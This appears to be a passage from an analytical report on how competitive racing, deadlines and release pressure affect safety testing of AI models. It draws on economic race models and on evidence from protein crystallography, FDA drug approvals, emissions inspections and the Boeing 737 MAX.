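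Waymo spent most of its development time making its cars reliable enough to drive with nobody at the wheel. It then had to buy and equip vehicles and prepare for each new city separately. By November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune. ChatGPT, by comparison, had passed 300 million weekly users two years after its launch. In November 2026 California also barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several of them drove into a construction closure.

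On this evidence, how quickly research becomes a product depends most on how much harm an error can do and how much physical work it takes to put the product into use. The effect of approval rules is hard to separate from the effect of danger, because governments usually require approval for products that can kill people. The comparison is little help in judging the effect of open publication, because all four products benefited from it. It also covers only four products, all of them successes, and they differ in other ways too.

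### What slows the transfer

Computing costs held back some AI methods for decades. The design behind the Toronto group's network dates from 1989, but training a large version was impractical until graphics chips became cheap and powerful. A calculation that cost $1,000 on such chips in 2006 cost about $2 in 2024, according to figures in Stanford HAI's report. Developers have since put the savings, and much more money, into training bigger models. A working method that needs too much computing per answer may still have to wait for cheaper chips, or reach only the customers who pay most.

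Unreliability is probably a bigger obstacle for products that act without supervision. Stanford HAI reported in early 2026 that AI agents were still failing about one in three attempts at tasks in standard tests. Small error rates add up over a long task, so an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Such an agent can still be useful to a programmer who checks every change, but not to a hospital that wants it to handle patients' records unsupervised.

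Companies also hold back papers. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. According to Stanford HAI, company authors wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers from 2022 but six of the top 100 from 2024, although the newer papers are still gaining citations. Gnewuch and Ruas suspect that companies are moving from conferences to their own websites, where they can publish without peer review.

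When a company delays publishing a paper, it slows other companies down and makes its own move from research to product look faster. If it develops a method in January and sells it in November, the lag is ten months. If it holds the paper back until July, anyone counting from publication will find a lag of four months. Outside researchers also lose six months in which they could have studied the method's risks.

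Governments have begun to restrict some releases. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, Lawfare published an analysis describing the result as a licensing system in practice, although the executive order behind it disclaims any licensing requirement. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, which is trivial compared with a two-year commercialisation lag but about as long as some outside evaluators get for all their testing.

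## What economic models say about racing, delay and safety

A company that can turn research into a product quickly still has to decide when to release it and how much testing to do first. Researchers have built mathematical models of how competition affects these decisions, in which each company does what is best for itself given what its rivals do.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and μ. Each chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

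The parameter μ sets how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 10, the best teams are usually so far ahead that dropping every precaution rarely changes who wins. If μ is 0.1, almost any team can win by taking fewer precautions than the rest.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. With e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and with e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

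Suppose two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, with μ = 1 and e = 1. If both take every precaution, each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team then lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. A safe win is worth 1 and a loss is worth 0, so this raises the team's expected payoff by about 0.01. The cut also adds a 1% risk of disaster, but only if that team wins, which happens about half the time, so the risk lowers its expected payoff by about 0.005. The team therefore gains by lowering its safety, and the other team has the same incentive.

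Further cuts become less attractive because winning is worth less when the winner's AI is more likely to fail. At a safety level of 0.5, another cut of 0.01 gains a team 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 and still loses it 0.005. Neither team can now do better by changing only its own safety level, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would have been if both had kept every precaution.

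The same reasoning works for any number of teams, n. A small cut of size ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. The cut costs ε/n, because the team wins one time in n. The gain equals the cost when

s = μ / (e × n)

and the teams take every precaution if this comes to 1 or more.

### More teams, more hostility and more information

With five teams instead of two, each team wins a fifth of the time. Cutting safety therefore harms a team less on average but benefits it just as much. Greater enmity between teams makes winning more valuable, which also encourages them to cut safety.

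The risks teams take also depend on what they know about each other. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. If every team knows every capability, the leader needs just enough speed to discourage the runner-up. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2, enmity is 0.5 and the leader's safety level is 0.4. To catch up, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety level to 0.2. Its AI would then succeed only 20% of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.2. If it lets the leader win, there is a 40% chance of a success worth 0.5 to the runner-up, so the expected payoff is also 0.2. The leader therefore can't raise its safety level above 0.4 without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake, and with a smaller lead it would have to choose a lower level.

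The table gives the chance of disaster from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas when μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, disaster is least likely when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. Adding teams usually raises the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is unlikely to be the best of five.

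*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) complicates the earlier result on information. In its model, rivals who learn each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. On balance, races are safer when rivals know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, except when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

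### When safer technology leads to more risk

Safety research can backfire if it makes a dangerous technology just safe enough to use. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two rival states whose technical knowledge grows randomly. At any point, a state can use the most powerful version of a technology it knows how to build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait.

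In one example, the weaker version carries a 5% risk of disaster each time a state uses it. If the risk from the most powerful version is above about 20%, both states can hold back from using it until they have fully mastered the technology. If the risk is below about 17%, they use it throughout the race. An improvement that cuts the risk from 21% to 16% therefore makes a disaster more likely, because the states switch from a version with a 5% risk to one with a 16% risk. A much larger cut, to 2% for instance, would still help.

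Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation. It is less of a problem between bitter enemies. They would often use the most powerful version anyway, so making it safer is a clear gain. The example also assumes that the states settle on the least dangerous outcome available to them, which real rivals may fail to do.

The greatest danger in a race can come from a state that is behind but still able to win by gambling, if it badly wants to avoid losing. A state that is far behind may give up, and one that is level has room for some caution, so a close race isn't always the most dangerous kind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental support. Participants in its simulated race were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. They also responded to their opponents' earlier choices, which suggests that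 one player's risk-taking can spread.

### What makes safety profitable

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the only benefit a team gets from precautions is a lower chance of disaster. Real companies can also benefit financially from safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how this works in most industries. Customers pay more for products they trust, and accidents damage a company's reputation. Courts can make a company compensate victims, and regulators can fine it or impose costly new rules.

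Askell and colleagues, all affiliated with OpenAI at the time, argue that each of these incentives is weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, so they can't reward the safer one. The developer may not know either, because researchers understand little about how neural networks reach decisions. Many victims are not customers, such as a defendant whom a court's software wrongly rates as dangerous. Regulators often lack the technical knowledge they need, and AI companies can move to another country fairly easily.

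Liability is also limited because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $100 million, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 million. A $50 million safeguard that removes the risk would benefit society overall but lose money for shareholders. Lawsuits are therefore a better incentive to prevent moderate harms than catastrophic ones.

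Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't compete by dropping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make established industries pay for more of the harm they cause. If so, competition does not inevitably erode safety, and governments could alter its effect on safety by changing how much unsafe products cost their makers.

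The argument also depends on how much a company gains by being first. Askell and colleagues concede that the advantage may be small, since later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show that competition can then make companies wait too long, in the hope that a rival's release will reveal the risks. Companies are more likely to release too early when being first is profitable and their technologies are similar. Chatbot technologies probably are similar, since nearly all of them use the transformer.

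### When rivals can slow down together

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once, but AI companies can watch one another for years and respond. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

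At top speed, a firm's progress raises its own profits at rate α and lowers its rival's at rate β. If the risk of disaster is constant whenever the leader is ahead of safety knowledge, two cutoffs determine what happens:

lower cutoff = (1 − g) × (α − β)  
upper cutoff = (1 − g) × α

Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits by 30% a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 25%, and safety knowledge advances at half the firms' top speed. If the annual risk of disaster is below 2.5%, the firms then can't sustain a safe pace, because either would profit by speeding up. If the risk is above 15%, racing all the time is a mistake even against a rival that never slows down, and the firms can sustain a safe pace.

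Between the cutoffs, the firms may either race or hold back. Both would prefer to hold back together, but a firm that slows down alone only gives up its lead, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms take longer to notice that a rival has sped up. If companies keep new models to themselves for a long time before releasing them, a firm that speeds up can build a bigger lead before anyone responds.

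Information about rivals therefore helps in this model but does harm in *Racing to the Precipice*, mainly because of timing. Armstrong and colleagues' teams can use the information only to decide how many corners to cut. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other over time, so they can also use it to check a rival's restraint and to threaten to race if the rival stops holding back.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify a race between AI labs. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses the best human experts in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Slowing down gives safety research more time, but it costs the lab money and lowers its chance of winning a commercial prize.

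A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than a certain amount, its hurdle:

hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs and r is the monthly cost of waiting for future profits. κ measures how much an early arrival improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs, Gan sets r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, which gives a hurdle of about 8.3% a month. If one rule bound all the labs, the hurdle would be only 0.25%, because no lab could gain on another by hurrying and the rule would reflect the danger to all of them.

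| Case | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three labs under a common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

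The 75% is an assumption that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also set κ so that three racing labs would choose to spend 50% of their computing power on research. The common rule in the fourth row nearly halts research, and the calculation leaves out what customers would gain or lose from that.

In Gan's model, labs also take more risk when the technology is safer, but not enough to cancel the benefit. If every lab devoted 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the labs would race faster, but the chance of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to 54%. By this reasoning, an agreement on safety audits can reduce risk without slowing anyone down. Gan applies this argument to the accord that six AI and chip companies signed with the White House in September 2026, which sets no limit on speed.

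In the same model, complete openness would remove the competitive reason to hurry, even though publication helps competitors catch up. If every lab published every finding immediately, no lab could get ahead. Real labs are far from this situation because they keep some research secret, release the rest late and have foreign rivals.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) use a different model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* and reach a similar conclusion about the number of competitors. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety while developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. In a market above a certain size, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off.

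### Why faster progress can call for slower adoption

A model can also estimate how fast society should adopt a technology. In Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses. If this disaster happens, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the damage there keeps growing as the technology becomes more powerful.

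Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the probability starts at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 quiet years the probability has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. It therefore makes sense to start with the least dangerous sectors and let the others wait. A sector should switch when

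this year's gain > chance of a disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × present value of all later losses

Faster improvement raises the gain, but it can raise the present value of a permanent loss much more. At a discount rate of 4%, a permanent loss that starts at $1 a year has a present value of about $71 if it grows by 2.6% a year, and $500 if it grows by 3.8% a year.

Suppose an old and a new technology start out equally good, and the old one improves by 2% a year. In year 40, a sector's old technology produces 100 units, and a disaster would do damage worth three times the new technology's output. If the new technology has improved by 2.6% a year, switching gains the sector 27 units that year and the expected loss from a disaster is about 19, so it should switch. If the new technology has improved by 3.8% a year, switching gains 105 units but the expected loss is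 about 172, so the sector should wait. Across the whole economy, full adoption takes about 40 years in the first case and almost 60 in the second.

Those dates deserve little weight because the 3.8% growth rate is so close to the 4% discount rate that losses in the distant future count heavily. The conclusion also reverses in sectors where a disaster would do less damage than the new technology is worth, so faster improvement there is a reason to adopt sooner.

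In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing early use, or barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. Existing law does something like the second when it requires clearance for diagnostic software but not for a general chatbot.

### Harms that appear only in use

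Acemoglu and Lensman assume that evidence of harm arrives at the same rate whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does, so society can learn about the danger by waiting. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) instead assumes that the chance of discovering a harm rises with the number of people using AI.

Suppose one period of use brings a benefit of 1, with a 40% chance that it also does harm worth 3. The average result is 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.2, so a regulator who could learn nothing from it would say no. But suppose full use is certain to reveal any harm by the end of the period, and the regulator can then withdraw the product. There is a 60% chance that AI turns out to be harmless and brings another benefit of 1 in the next period, which is worth 0.9 today. The total is −0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.34, so immediate adoption is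 now better than none. It remains so as long as the chance of harm is below about 49%. (The January 2024 draft of the paper prints a higher limit, because of a sign error.)

If nobody can withdraw the product, the harm continues into the second period and full adoption loses 0.38 on average. Gans finds that irreversibility makes an optimistic regulator more cautious, while a pessimistic one may still allow limited use to learn.

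The two papers differ mainly over whether evidence of harm comes with time or with use. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption in a few sectors might be a useful experiment, and Gans accepts that laboratory testing favours delay when adoption is hard to reverse. For AI, whether evidence comes with time or with use depends on the harm. Before the public has access to a model, testers can find out whether it will help with a biological weapon. They are much less likely to discover in advance how a chatbot will affect students' motivation, because that depends on how millions of people change their behaviour.

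Even when a company can learn about harms only through use, it may not need everyone to use the product. In Gans's model, a release to 10% of users has only a 10% chance of revealing a harm. In practice, a company with a million users may already see most of the faults it would see with a hundred million. If a release to 10% of users had a 90% chance of revealing the harm, its expected value in the example would be about 0.45, compared with 0.34 for releasing to everyone at once. The need to learn from use is therefore a better argument for early, limited release than for rapid release to everyone.

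The regulator in Gans's model also acts as soon as harm appears. AI companies may not, since the Belfer Center's review found that they seldom gave an adequate public response to serious findings from outside evaluators. If they respond just as rarely to harms that appear in use, early release exposes people to those harms without the benefit that justified releasing early.

### How well the assumptions fit AI companies

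Armstrong and colleagues assume that the race has one finish line and one winner. The AI race has no obvious end so far, and coming second pays well: in early 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was about three-quarters of OpenAI's. A valuable second place reduces the incentive to cut corners, as lower enmity does. The assumption would fit better if a company's models sped up its own research so much that rivals could never catch up. Askell and colleagues warn that customers and courts would then do little to encourage safety, since the leader could pull away before either had time to react.

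Precautions don't always slow a company down. Training with human feedback taught AI models to refuse some harmful requests, but it also taught them to follow instructions, which customers wanted. A company has a commercial reason to do that kind of safety work even in a race. Months of outside testing before a launch are much closer to the trade-off between safety and speed in the economic models.

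Most of the race models involve a catastrophe that hurts every competitor. That description fits a loss of control over AI, but not an ordinary harm such as bad medical advice, which may damage one company's reputation and send its customers to a rival. Competition can then encourage safety, provided customers learn which company was at fault.

The companies in these models also know how much risk they are taking. Real companies may underestimate it, and would then test too little even without a rival. Slowing the race wouldn't correct that mistake unless they used the extra time to check their risk estimates.

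Some of the models don't let labs choose how much to invest in safety. Gan fixes the share of computing power that labs use for safety. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI between two identical players who learn about safety at a fixed rate.

A result is more believable when models with different assumptions produce it. Having more competitors increases the risk in every case Gan calculates, in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, and in most of Armstrong and colleagues' cases. The models give mixed results on the effect of information, so theory alone can't settle whether companies should have to reveal how capable their unreleased AI models are.

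The economic models don't give a reliable estimate of the size of the effect, because their results depend heavily on quantities that have not been measured. In the two-team race, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of disaster from 50% to zero. In Gan's model, halving the advantage of arriving early reduces the chance from 75% to 49%, and doubling the advantage raises it to 81%. A better estimate would require data on how much business a company loses by releasing an AI model a month later, and none of these economic models includes such data. Researchers have, however, measured how deadlines and rivals affected the quality of work in other fields.

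## What deadlines and competition did to quality in other fields

It is hard to show that haste lowers quality, because haste is not assigned at random. A difficult project may attract rivals and also turn out badly, while a skilled team may be both fast and careful. The most useful studies compare rushed work with similar work that people had little reason to rush.

### The race to solve proteins

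In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) come closest to isolating the effect of competition. They studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, mostly by firing X-rays at protein crystals. The first team to publish a structure gets more credit than the second. Few other fields have such objective measures of quality. Scientists deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that scores each one on how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the proposed shape fits the data, and how much of the shape is physically implausible.

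A scientist with a nearly finished protein structure can publish now or spend another month improving it. Suppose the month would raise the structure's quality from 80% to 84% of the best possible. Without a rival, waiting is probably worthwhile. But suppose a rival is working on the same structure, the runner-up gets half the credit, and waiting lowers the scientist's chance of finishing first from 60% to 50%. Publishing now earns 0.80 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.64 of the possible reward, and waiting earns 0.84 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.63, so the scientist publishes. The most promising proteins attract the most rivals, so Hill and Stein expected the most important structures to have the lowest quality.

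To test this, Hill and Stein predicted how often other papers would cite the first structure of each of about 20,000 proteins, using only facts that scientists knew before they started, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers already discussed it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. Teams working on the higher-ranked proteins were about 60% more likely to be racing a rival and finished about two and a half months sooner. Their structures scored 0.7 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average structure down to about the bottom quarter.

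### Was it haste or difficulty?

Because promising proteins may be harder to solve, Hill and Stein adjusted for protein size, which strongly predicts quality, and the estimate shrank by only about 10%. They also found that the same scientist tended to do worse work on more promising proteins, so the result doesn't depend on careless scientists choosing famous targets.

Hill and Stein's best evidence comes from structural-genomics groups, which governments funded to solve the structures of a wide variety of proteins. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures and have less reason to race. Their quality fell much less steeply on promising proteins than other groups' did, which suggests that difficulty doesn't explain the whole pattern. Subtracting their decline from everyone else's leaves a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations, which Hill and Stein attribute to competition.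 They consider this a cautious estimate, because the structural-genomics groups may have raced a little too.

| Comparison | Time | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Promising proteins against unpromising ones | 2.5 months shorter | 0.7 standard deviations lower |
| The same, after subtracting the pattern in structural-genomics groups | Over 4 months shorter | 0.4 standard deviations lower |
| Human proteins against those of other organisms | About 2 months shorter | 0.2 standard deviations lower |
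| Survey: a rival is very likely against very unlikely | 6 months shorter | 3.4% lower on an index of planned checks |

Human proteins attract more races than other proteins, probably because of their medical uses, but are no more complex. The third row is based on the assumption that competition is therefore the only reason for the difference in quality, which nobody can fully verify.

The survey is the only one of these comparisons that assigned competition at random. Hill and Stein asked structural biologists to imagine a project, and told some of them that another team was almost certainly working on it and others that probably nobody was. Those who expected a rival planned to spend 11 months on the project instead of 17. They planned to skip very few checks, although the cuts were larger, at 5–10%, for repeating key experiments and running extra ones. Only 309 of about 3,000 scientists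 completed the survey, and their answers describe plans for an imagined project rather than actual behavior. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers found similar effects in most other fields.

Speed alone did not lower quality. The structural-genomics groups took about seven months to get from X-ray data to a deposited structure, while other scientists took about 20, yet the groups' work was at least as good. They saved much of that time by not writing papers. An AI company could likewise release a model sooner by cutting paperwork or running tests in parallel, without making the model less safe.

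### What it cost to fix the rushed work

When Hill and Stein replaced each rushed structure with the best version from later teams, about three-quarters of the lost quality came back. The first improvement took an average of 3.1 years to appear, and the best version took 4.1. Until then, anyone who needed the structure had to use the rushed one. About 35% of the structures from competing scientists were too coarse for designing drugs, though racing caused only some of those failures.

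The repairs were also expensive. A better structure usually needs a new crystal and a new experiment, so the second team has to repeat most of the work. Hill and Stein estimate that repairs have cost $2.3–6.6 billion since 1971, at around $120,000 per structure, or $1.5–8.8 billion if the price per structure also varies. The range is wide because it is hard to tell which repeated structures were repairs. The estimate leaves out the benefits of competition, such as harder work and earlier publication.

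Structural biologists once had an informal custom that limited competition. When a team announced that it had crystallised a protein, other teams usually left that protein alone. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarce.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had target dates for deciding on new drugs, currently ten months for a standard review and six for a priority one. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs the agency approved in the last two months before its deadline with those it approved at other times. The odds of a later withdrawal for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved just before the deadline. Withdrawals are rare, so the estimate was very imprecise, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 27.8.

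The FDA disputed the finding and pointed out errors in the data. Carpenter accepted some of the corrections but said the agency's own records also contained mistakes and the conclusion still held, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. In the corrected data, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later had severe safety problems. That is only about 13 drugs, so reclassifying a few could noticeably change the result. Carpenter and three co-authors found the same pattern in a fuller analysis in 2012.

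The main difficulty remains even with correct dates. Reviewers may approve the easy drugs early and argue about the doubtful ones until the last week, so the drugs approved near the deadline would be riskier even if nobody had skipped any checks.

*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) examines drug approvals around informal deadlines, which have no legal force. Approvals surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. In data from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.6% of approvals came in December, compared with 8.3% if they were spread evenly. Drugs approved just before these deadlines led to more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially the drugs that regulators had rushed most. A drug is unlikely to be more dangerous because its review happened to end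 near a holiday, but officials choose which pending drugs to finish before they leave, so the drugs approved then may still differ from the others.

Carpenter blamed the legal deadlines for the extra harm, but Cohen and colleagues found that the deadlines did not drive it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*. The FDA replied that almost 40% of its approvals came in December during the 1980s and up to 1992, and that it has spread them more evenly since. Much of the American surge may therefore date from that period.

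Even if deadlines made some decisions worse, patients may have gained overall. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that the faster reviews saved 140,000–310,000 years of life by making good drugs available sooner, while drugs that were later withdrawn led to the loss of at most about 56,000. Releasing a medical AI system a month early might save lives on that scale, though releasing a chatbot early rarely does.

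### Inspectors who want to keep their customers

New York State licenses private garages to test whether cars pollute too much. Drivers want to pass, and a garage that passes them may win repair work worth thousands of dollars a year. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) used 28 million tests at 11,423 stations to examine whether competition made inspectors more lenient.

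Each additional nearby competitor, up to the sixth, raised the share of cars that inspection stations passed. When facing competition, new stations were more lenient than established ones. Competition had less effect on stations whose customers were unlikely to leave.

Bennett and colleagues could not directly observe which cars should have failed, so they compared two kinds of test to rule out the possibility that areas with more competition had cleaner cars. For cars built before 1996, the inspector measures the exhaust and can cheat by making a temporary adjustment or testing a cleaner car. For newer cars, the inspector reads the car's own computer, which is harder to fool. Competition increased leniency significantly more for the older cars, where cheating was easier, as one would expect if inspectors were bending the rules.

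Other research suggests that such cheating is common. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates from California, Mexico and New York that 20–50% of cars that should fail instead pass fraudulently. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its emissions limits, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing immediately passed.

This is evidence about competition rather than haste, since an honest test doesn't necessarily take longer than a dishonest one. It matters for AI because some developers choose their own outside evaluators. An evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, like a garage that wants the repair work. Leniency would be easier to detect if outsiders could repeat the tests.

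Competition can also improve safety. Companies under more competitive pressure tend to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries, according to research described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?*. This is compatible with the emissions-test results if competition gives people more of what they notice and want. A driver gains from a false pass on an emissions test while other people breathe the fumes, but a company with a bad injury record may lose staff and customers. As Askell and colleagues noted, many people harmed by AI are not customers, so competition may do little to protect them.

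### Why faster projects often turn out better

Studies of product development often find that speed and quality go together. Tang and colleagues cite Kessler and Bierly (2002), who studied 75 projects and found that faster ones tended to produce better products. Those projects were probably the same sample, drawn from ten large American companies, that Kessler, Bierly and Gopalakrishnan used in *Internal vs. external learning in new product development*. Tang and colleagues also cite two later studies with similar findings. But *New product development speed*, by Chen, Reilly and Lynn, describes the wider literature as inconsistent and questions whether faster is always better.

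The positive correlation is evidence against the idea that quick work must be poor, but it doesn't show that a given team would do better by hurrying. Suppose experienced teams take ten months and score 80 for quality, while inexperienced teams take 16 months and score 60. If a manager makes every team finish two months early and each loses five points as a result, the experienced teams take eight months and score 75, while the inexperienced teams take 14 months and score 55. The faster projects still score higher, even though hurrying lowered every team's score.

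Some evidence points to this explanation. *Speeding up the pace of new product development* (1999) links faster projects to clear time goals and to team members who had been in place longer. Experienced teams may well make better products too. Also, a team that discovers a serious fault has to stop and fix it, so a bad design can end up both late and poor.

The same research found that projects with frequent product testing took longer. If the testing caused the delay, managers could save time by testing less, which is the fear about AI. But teams probably test troubled products more often, which could also explain the finding.

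### The Boeing 737 MAX

None of these studies follows a safety decision through a company. The Boeing 737 MAX is one of the few cases where investigators could, because two crashes led to the release of many internal documents.

Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in December 2010. In July 2011 American Airlines, long a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy 260 Airbus aircraft, and Boeing launched the 737 MAX the following month. Boeing put larger engines on a design from the 1960s. The engines changed how the aircraft handled at steep angles, so Boeing added software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

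The US House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, describes how commercial pressure affected the design of the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training to fly it, and had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if they did need it. Boeing's staff therefore had a reason to play down MCAS, an automatic flight-control system, and the company persuaded the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave it out of the pilots' manual. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic, but Boeing continued to assume that pilots would react within four seconds.

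Boeing employees did some of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents reported perceiving potential "undue pressure" in that role.

The MAX case is weaker evidence about speed than it first seems. The plane's schedule was not unusually short, at five years and nine months from launch to first delivery, compared with just over five years for the rival Airbus. Much of the pressure came from the promise about training, which was about cost. People also study the MAX because it crashed, and hurried aircraft that turned out fine don't get the same scrutiny. The documents do show that a company can have years available and still disregard a warning that threatens its schedule or a sale.

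After the first MAX crash, Boeing began work on a software fix, and the FAA told airlines how pilots should respond in the meantime. In December 2018 the agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying, and the second crash came 19 weeks after the first, before the fix was ready. Regulators then grounded the MAX, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again until November 2020.

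### What carries over to AI

Hill and Stein name three conditions under which racing lowers quality in other fields: researchers agree on which projects are valuable, those who finish late lose a lot, and quality comes from steady effort rather than lucky breakthroughs. AI companies clearly agree that more capable models are valuable. How much a company loses by releasing late is less certain, since the second-placed company still earns billions. Some safety work, such as running more tests and fixing the faults they reveal, is steady effort that extra weeks would improve. Other safety work needs a scientific advance, which a few more weeks before a launch would seldom produce.

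The drug studies suggest caution about fixed review periods. If a government gives reviewers 30 days to examine a model, doubtful cases may pile up at the deadline, and reviewers may approve them because time has run out. Reviewers are under less pressure to approve a doubtful model if they can extend the period when a test reveals something worrying.

AI differs most from protein structures in how errors are repaired. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it for every user at once, without starting again from a new crystal. The billions that structural biologists spent on repeated experiments are therefore a poor guide to what haste costs an AI company. But the 737 MAX also had a fault that software could correct, and people were still at risk while the aircraft kept flying without the correction. To protect people, an AI company has to notice the fault, accept that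 it is serious, and restrict the model until the correction works.

Some harms are permanent however quickly the company acts. Correcting a chatbot doesn't help someone who has already followed its dangerous medical advice, or erase weapon instructions that a user has already received. Releasing a model's weights is also irreversible, because the developer can't delete the copies other people have downloaded or make them install a safer version. Anthropic could withdraw its two models in June 2026 because customers used them through a service rather than holding copies. Users who have the weights can also remove many safeguards with further training. Outside researchers can examine such a model more freely and may find its faults sooner, but a corrected version protects people only if whoever runs the old one chooses to replace it.

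## What AI companies' records show about testing time and commitments

System cards, outside evaluators' reports and successive versions of safety frameworks record AI companies' safety work. The companies wrote or approved many of these documents. Journalists' accounts fill some of the gaps but often rely on anonymous sources.

### From six months to about a week

OpenAI spent roughly six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only after two months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025).

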